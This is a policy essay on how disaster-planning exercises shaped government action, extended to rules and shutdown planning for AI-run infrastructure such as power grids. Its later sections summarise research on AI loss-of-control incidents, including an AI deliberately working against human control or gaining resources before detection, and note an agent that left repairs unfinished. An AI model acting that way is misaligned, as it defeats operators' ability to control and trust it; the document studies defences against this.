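Hurricane Pam was an invented storm that FEMA and Louisiana officials used in a planning exercise in July 2004. Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) describes a slow Category 3 hurricane with winds of 120 miles per hour that pushed water over the levees of New Orleans. In the scenario, more than a million people left, the storm destroyed at least 500,000 buildings, and about 60,000 people died. The resulting action plan included 1,000 shelters.

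Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later, on 29 August 2005. Much of New Orleans flooded, and tens of thousands of people along the coast lacked essentials for almost a week. *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), a Senate committee's report on the response, puts the death toll at more than 1,500. The exercise had therefore overstated deaths by a factor of up to 40. That error mattered little, because the exercise's main conclusion was that a hurricane could flood the city and overwhelm the local authorities. The committee found that Pam and other exercises had warned federal, state and local officials of the consequences of such a storm.

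#### The unfinished plan

The planning had started late and with too little money. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate report, describes an early funding request that FEMA did not answer. In spring 2001 FEMA's new director visited New Orleans and was surprised to find no federal plan for a catastrophic hurricane there. The exercise took place three years later.

FEMA then cut the budget. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, said at a hearing that the states had wanted to rehearse an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, but the cut forced them to leave out the evacuation and simulate a less severe storm (Government Executive, *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill*, 2006). A follow-up session was delayed until July 2005, a month before Katrina, and produced no further planning documents in time for the hurricane.

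In the real storm, levees and floodwalls did break, and many people without cars were still in the city. The cuts had removed two of the most important parts of the disaster from the exercise. Leaving out a step can also create false confidence that it will be handled. One question in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-403* was whether the exercise had given FEMA the impression that Louisiana had evacuation under control.

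Even a finished plan would have needed people and supplies. According to views appended to *Hurricane Katrina*, FEMA's director Michael Brown had repeatedly told the White House that his agency lacked the money and staff for a catastrophe. Brown lost his job over Katrina and had an interest in sharing the blame, but the cuts to the exercise are consistent with his account. The committee also thought Louisiana should have more seriously considered filling the funding gaps itself.

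The exercise was of some use. State and local officials argued that ideas from it, which they used during Katrina, had reduced the damage, but Perla and McGrady see no sign that it helped FEMA. Both views may be correct, since a local official can use a good idea about shelters immediately, while a federal agency needs to have trucks, contracts and staff in place. In *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, Fontenot (2006), who had been Louisiana's chief of emergency planning, calls the exercise the beginning of an effort to understand and prepare for such a hurricane.

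### Which findings governments carried out

| Exercise | Who was responsible afterwards | Money | Next major real event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver 97 | Defense Department, later a task force commander | From the defence budget | Solar Sunrise, after 8 months | New task force |
| Proud Prophet | Nobody publicly named | Little needed | War scare, after 5 months | Disputed |
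| Dark Winter | No government owner | Available after the attacks | Attacks of 11 September and anthrax letters, after 3 months | Large vaccine order, probably due mainly to the attacks |
| Exercise Cygnus | A board led jointly by two departments | Too little | Covid-19, after more than 3 years | 8 of 22 lessons complete by June 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion | HHS, without power over other departments | Too little until March 2020 | Covid-19, after 5 months | Improvised solutions |
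| Hurricane Pam | FEMA and Louisiana | Cut | Katrina, after 13 months | Unfinished plan |

A shock after an exercise helps only if it leaves time to act. Solar Sunrise and the anthrax letters frightened officials but did much less damage than the attacks simulated in the two exercises, so the government could still prepare for something worse. After Cygnus, Crimson Contagion and Hurricane Pam, the shock that got people's attention was the disaster itself, when it was too late to prepare.

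Complicated work seems to need a named owner, but naming one is far from enough. The Cygnus board didn't have the staff to carry out its task, and HHS lacked the authority to match its responsibility. With Hurricane Pam, the state depended on federal money, and the federal agency may have assumed that the state was handling evacuation. A useful owner has a budget, can give orders to the people who must do the work, and has to report to someone who will notice if the meetings stop.

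Senior players matter less than Proud Prophet's fame suggests. Weinberger's presence had no visible effect on the formal guidance, and Dark Winter's players were former officials who could no longer order anything, though their access to Congress and the press helped spread the finding. Repeating exercises without consequences didn't help much either, as with GridEx. Cygnus repeated many lessons from a decade of earlier British exercises, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concludes that exercises and reports had become an end in themselves.

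The kind of remedy may explain more than any of these factors. The Defense Department could create an internal task force, and the health department could order vaccine with one contract, but preparing social care for a pandemic requires hundreds of councils and thousands of private care homes to act. The smallpox programme shows the same contrast. The government bought the vaccine and hoped in 2003 to vaccinate nearly half a million health workers, but only about 40,000 volunteered.

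Six cases are too few to show which factor is decisive. Five factors that are either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and in these cases several of them occurred together. All six exercises are also famous, usually because a dramatic event followed. An exercise that led a ministry to quietly prevent a disaster would not appear on such a list. Shocks may therefore seem important partly because people remember the exercises that came before them.

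Records of ordinary exercises would provide better evidence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call on the UK's governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* adds that an action plan should follow within six months and that all these documents should go into one online archive. The UK Government (2025) has published updates on its progress on the recommendations. If the archive becomes complete, researchers could count how many lessons from all of a given year's exercises, including the forgotten ones, were carried out.

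## From simulation findings to rules for AI-run infrastructure

In the United States, an exercise about AI has already fed into official guidance. On 13 June 2024, more than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for what CISA calls the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. CISA ran the exercise through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private companies, and published a playbook on such incidents seven months later.

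### CISA's exercises and the playbook

Participants responded to a simulated cyberattack on an important AI system. The scenario didn't cover an AI that fails while running infrastructure or one that attacks it, but it is still relevant to infrastructure because attackers could compromise an AI that runs a water plant. The participants CISA named included OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency, but no utilities.

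CISA did not reveal the scenario at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), but has since published it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that a second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were integrating AI into their operations. It came closer to AI-run infrastructure, but CISA lists no scenario for it.

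The press release on the first exercise already announced a playbook for the end of the year, so the exercises did not give CISA the idea of writing one, but they probably influenced its contents. Clayton Romans, an official at the collaborative, told Axios that the first exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and helped companies learn whom to contact in the government. The finished playbook deals with this subject. CISA describes it as a guide to sharing information about incidents voluntarily, which also explains what the agency may do with that information. The second exercise is more closely linked to the text because its participants worked with a draft.

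Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that about 150 specialists in the two exercises had shaped the playbook. But CISA's page on the exercises provides neither the draft nor an after-action report, so readers can't tell from that page what the exercises changed in the playbook.

In *Thoughts*, the blogger josephtlucas, who appears to have taken part, praises the exercise but considers "information sharing" too broad a problem. Cloud providers, security vendors and government departments hold different information and have different reasons to withhold it. They may already have the channels they need but stay silent because they think the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits. If so, a playbook for voluntary sharing doesn't remove the main obstacle. The blogger also doubts that AI incidents differ much from other security incidents, whereas participants told Axios that AI incidents require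 a different playbook. The exercise could have tested this by running the same attack against ordinary software.

In their December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies referred utilities to the playbook. The exercises' documented contribution to rules for AI-run infrastructure is therefore mainly about who informs whom. CISA's description of the playbook doesn't mention how to switch off a faulty AI or run a plant without it.

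### What supports the main recommendations

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, and independent evaluators check only a limited part of this work. Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on criteria for detection and to consider mandatory reporting. They also want developers to write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Containment may still fail if the AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

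*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to adversarial and accidental losses of control. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately works against human control. An accidental one happens without that intent, for example when AI agents interact too fast for people to intervene, or when an organisation relies on AI for so long that its staff lose the skills to manage without it. For accidental incidents, the paper proposes circuit-breakers, which are automatic safeguards that are set up in advance and easy to reset. For adversarial incidents, it proposes escalation, in which increasingly senior authorities order increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

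He also divides the measures into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks, computing or robots more widely, and class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power. As a rule of thumb, officials should use a class of measures once the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause.

A utility would have to adapt this framework. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit-breaker to disconnect the AI by default. This makes sense for an AI in a data centre, but if the AI runs the grid, disconnecting it is safe only when staff or simpler controls can take over immediately. Dispatchers would also need to know whether a failure is accidental or adversarial, but he leaves detection and verification to future work. His definition of loss of control covers only cases where regaining control is extremely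 costly or impossible. It excludes an AI dispatcher that makes mistakes but can still be switched off, which may be the kind of failure utilities see most often.

Five recommendations recur in these works and in the exercises. The table grades the published evidence for each.

| Recommendation | Did players ask for it? | Did anyone compare runs with and without it? | Did anyone test it on equipment? | Did it hold across many scenarios? |
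|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown | Yes, in all four runs of Robot Insurgency | No | No published results | Not shown |
| Manual fallback | Partly: they wanted backup systems | No | Yes, in Ukraine in 2015, against human attackers | Not shown |
| Agreed crisis thresholds | European officials struggled without them | No | No | Not shown |
| Independent evaluation | European officials had to rely on the developer | No | Only on simulated grids | Not shown |
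| Attribution capacity | Yes, in Robot Insurgency | No, but RAND has suggested it | No | Not shown |

When players ask for a measure, it suggests that the measure seems useful to people imagining a crisis. Comparing runs with and without the measure can show whether it changes decisions, and testing it on equipment can show whether it works. Using results from many scenarios helps avoid choosing a measure that suits only one.

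Manual fallback has the best evidence, because Ukrainian crews used it to restore power on a real grid. Targeted shutdown is at least as popular with players but has much less evidence. Crews on the Department of Energy's test grid may have practised something similar, but there are no public results.

Crisis thresholds would be fairly easy to test, as the published scores of American reactor staff show. A utility could apply a proposed threshold to a year of its own records and count how often the threshold would have led it to declare an emergency without cause. Somebody would still have to write the threshold, however. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, Peter Huang, a participant in another crisis simulation, says that no plan or manual exists for such events, and that writing one to cover every scenario seems impossible.

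The evidence for independent evaluation is indirect. In tests on simulated grids, a separate program found repairs that an AI agent had left unfinished, which supports checking an agent's work independently. The tests don't show that an outside evaluator would find more faults than a competent utility would.

Replacing players with experts doesn't by itself improve the grade of the evidence. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American specialists because it remains uncertain how well the available legal and policy measures work. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. This method can identify the measures that experts find most promising, but it can't test physical outcomes, such as whether a pump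 will restart.

### Choosing a response before knowing the cause

Officials may have to choose a response before they know what has gone wrong. RAND researchers developed robust decision-making for problems in which nobody can agree on the probabilities. The aim is to find a choice that does tolerably well in many possible situations, instead of the best choice for the most likely one. A common measure is regret, defined here as the extra loss compared with the best available choice in the same situation.

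The table gives illustrative losses in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Response | Local malfunction | Widespread compromise | False alarm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 50 (35) | 500 (440) | 0 (0) | 440 |
| Targeted shutdown | 15 (0) | 200 (140) | 5 (5) | 140 |
| General shutdown | 40 (25) | 60 (0) | 120 (120) | 120 |

In a widespread compromise, for example, a general shutdown limits the loss to $60 million. A targeted shutdown misses some of the affected systems and loses $200 million, so its regret is $140 million. The largest possible regret is slightly smaller for the general shutdown, so officials who want to minimize it should choose that option.

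If a mistaken general shutdown costs $150 million instead of $120 million, the general shutdown's largest regret is also $150 million, and the targeted shutdown ranks first. The ranking changes at $140 million. Discussion exercises can't measure the cost of a mistaken general shutdown, because no customer loses power when participants order one. An estimate would have to come from a computer simulation of the outage, records of past blackouts and trials of manual operation.

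A better-targeted shutdown could also change the result. If the utility knew its systems well enough to reduce the loss in a widespread compromise from $200 million to $175 million, the largest regret for a targeted shutdown would fall to $115 million, slightly less than for a general shutdown. A list of which systems to disconnect first could therefore make a targeted shutdown the better choice, but players in Robot Insurgency didn't have one.

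Maximum regret also doesn't depend on how likely each situation is. With the original losses, a targeted shutdown has the lower average loss if widespread compromises make up less than 15% of cases, regardless of how the rest divide between malfunctions and false alarms. A general shutdown has the lower average loss if they make up more than about 45%. Between these values, which shutdown has the lower average loss depends on the share of false alarms. Officials who can say only that a widespread compromise is quite unlikely may therefore have good reason to prefer the targeted shutdown, even though the general one has the smaller maximum regret.

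They could also begin with a targeted shutdown and extend it once they have confirmed a widespread compromise. Suppose the delay raises the loss in that case from $60 million to $110 million. The regrets are then $0, $50 million and $5 million, and the largest is much lower than with either shutdown alone. But if attribution takes so long that the loss reaches $180 million, the largest regret rises to $120 million and the advantage over an immediate general shutdown is gone. Attribution capacity is therefore most valuable to a utility that can adjust its shutdown in response to the findings.

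Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb also requires the missing estimate of what a general shutdown would cost, because officials can't set the threshold without it. If a shutdown would cost $120 million, a malfunction that threatens $50 million of damage wouldn't justify one, but a compromise that threatens $500 million would.

A full analysis would vary all these figures over thousands of computer runs and look for the conditions under which each option fails badly. Officials who disagree about the probabilities might still agree on an option after seeing the results, or learn which figure they most need to measure.

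### What present rules require utilities to test

The 2025 principles by CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and their partners contain the most detailed advice on testing. Utilities should first try an AI on equipment reserved for tests, then on more realistic systems that don't serve customers. The second stage includes hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real controllers operate a simulated plant. The AI should go into the working plant for further testing only after these tests.

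CISA and its partners also advise utilities to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, for instance when the AI performs too poorly. They recommend that utilities add AI failures to their existing safety and incident plans, including ways to bypass or replace the AI, and that contracts give the operator control over disabling AI features. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

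This advice is voluntary, and each utility chooses its own thresholds. It is also more specific about testing the AI than about testing the staff who would have to take over from it. In a worked example, a fictional company uses AI to predict generator failures and measures success by 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. These measures are reasonable for an AI that only gives advice, but they would not show whether a utility's staff could take over from an AI dispatcher.

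The European Union's binding AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must test such a system against measures defined beforehand, and design it so that people can disregard its output or bring it to a safe stop. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would have applied from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

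The Act may not cover every AI that runs infrastructure. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high fits this description better than an AI that decides which power stations run. For the systems it does cover, the Act requires a way to stop the AI but doesn't require the operator to show that a night shift can keep the water running afterwards.

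In the United States, two state regulators have started by asking utilities what AI they use. New York ordered a full list in September 2026. On 24 March 2026, Arizona opened an inquiry into AI in the daily operation of plants and distribution systems, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026). EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) reports that electric, gas and larger water utilities must describe their use of AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and procurement, and that a workshop will follow. The inquiry's title refers to delivering energy and water "more efficiently and reliably", so the commission seems at least as interested in adopting AI as in its failures.

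| Rule | Binding? | What it requires or advises | Test of manual fallback by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles by CISA and partners | No | Staged tests of the AI, thresholds for withdrawing it, plans for its failure | Plans and training advised, no standard to meet |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties postponed | Tests of the AI, a means to stop it, competent overseers | None prescribed |
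| New York order | Yes | A list of AI uses | None |
| Arizona inquiry | Utilities must answer | A description of AI uses | None |

The inventories could still help with a problem seen in RAND's American and European exercises, where players didn't know which systems were most exposed. If utilities stated for each AI whether it advises or sends commands, who can disconnect it and what would take over, regulators would have much of the information they need to plan a targeted shutdown and could see which utilities should test manual fallback first.

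### The dispute over making rules from exercises

Whoever pays for an exercise usually chooses what goes wrong in it. Several companies in CISA's first exercise, including HiddenLayer and Protect AI, sell protection for AI systems. They know the subject well, but they benefit when officials worry about attacks on AI, and would benefit much less from a scenario in which an AI dispatcher works from an outdated map of the grid. A rule based on the exercise can reflect this emphasis on attacks even if everyone involved was honest.

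Dramatic scenarios can also distract officials from ordinary failures. Suppose faulty sensors cause a utility's AI to make a $2 million mistake three times a year, while a widespread compromise would cost $500 million but happens once in 200 years. The sensor failures cost $6 million a year on average and the compromise $2.5 million. Officials who have spent a day responding to a simulated compromise will probably want to spend most of the budget on that threat. They may be right to give extra weight to a loss that could bankrupt the utility, but they should compare the two figures first.

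The main argument for basing rules on simulations is that there are hardly any accidents to learn from. The United States tightened its rules for reactor operators only after the accident at Three Mile Island. If regulators wait for a comparable failure of an AI-run grid, customers will be harmed before regulators have the evidence. An exercise costs little and can reveal before any accident that nobody has the authority to disconnect the AI.

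This is a good argument for acting without an accident record, but a weaker one for relying on discussion. Simulator studies and equipment tests don't require an accident either, and they can measure times and losses that people in a discussion have to guess. The record also isn't completely empty, because older automation has failed often enough to provide evidence on misleading displays, badly set relays and crews out of practice.

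A rule should also need more evidence if a mistake would do more harm. A request from players is enough to justify requiring each utility to name the person who may disconnect its AI, because that rule would do little harm even if it proved useless. A duty to install remote shutdown switches in every controller could do more harm, because the switches cost money, may fail and could help an attacker. Before imposing it, a regulator should want tests on equipment and a comparison with the alternatives.

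### A paired exercise

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to make utilities prepare for a targeted shutdown of their AI controllers. A paired exercise on a simulated grid could test whether this preparation helps. Two similarly experienced crews from the same utility each take charge of an identical region, where AI controllers run groups of power stations and batteries. One crew, chosen by lot, gets a list of the controllers, a description of what depends on each, and a separate switch for each. The other crew can only shut down all the controllers at once. Either crew may also leave the AI running.

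Each crew completes three sessions, in a random order that is the same for both crews in a pair. In one session, one controller uses an outdated map of the network. In another, a faulty update has affected most of the controllers. In the remaining session, the AI works properly but a defective alarm signals a fault. The crews don't know which session they are in, and long uneventful periods make it harder to guess when something will happen.

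The organisers record when the crew notices a problem, what it disconnects and how much electricity customers go without, so that they can estimate the losses in the regret table. The two crews' results give the losses for targeted and general shutdown, and a run without any intervention gives those for no override. If a mistaken general shutdown leaves 10,000 megawatt-hours undelivered and each costs customers $12,000, the loss is $120 million. If the crew takes longer to restore supply and the shortfall is 12,500 megawatt-hours, the loss is $150 million, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

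Some crews will recognise the false alarm and do nothing, so the organisers should report both the cost of a mistaken shutdown and the average cost over all crews, including those that made no mistake. The first figure belongs in the regret table. The regulator also needs the second, because a rule affects how often crews make the mistake as well as how much each mistake costs.

Eight pairs can be enough for a clear result if the organisers decide beforehand to compare each crew's total loss over the three sessions. If the list and switches made no difference, each crew in a pair would be equally likely to do better, and the chance of the same side winning all eight comparisons would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%. The chance of either side winning at least seven would be 7%, just above the usual 5% threshold, so detecting a less consistent advantage would require more pairs.

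To limit the sponsor's influence, supporters and opponents of the rule could each write half the faults, and an independent engineer could check that the faults are realistic. Some switches should be real hardware, so that they can fail. The result would apply most directly to the tested version of the AI and to utilities with similar crews and networks, so a regulator would want at least one other utility to repeat the exercise before making the rule general.

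The exercise might also lead to a better rule than the one being tested. If the crews with the list do better against a single faulty controller but lose time when most controllers are affected, the regulator could require the list and limit how long a crew may search before it withdraws every controller.
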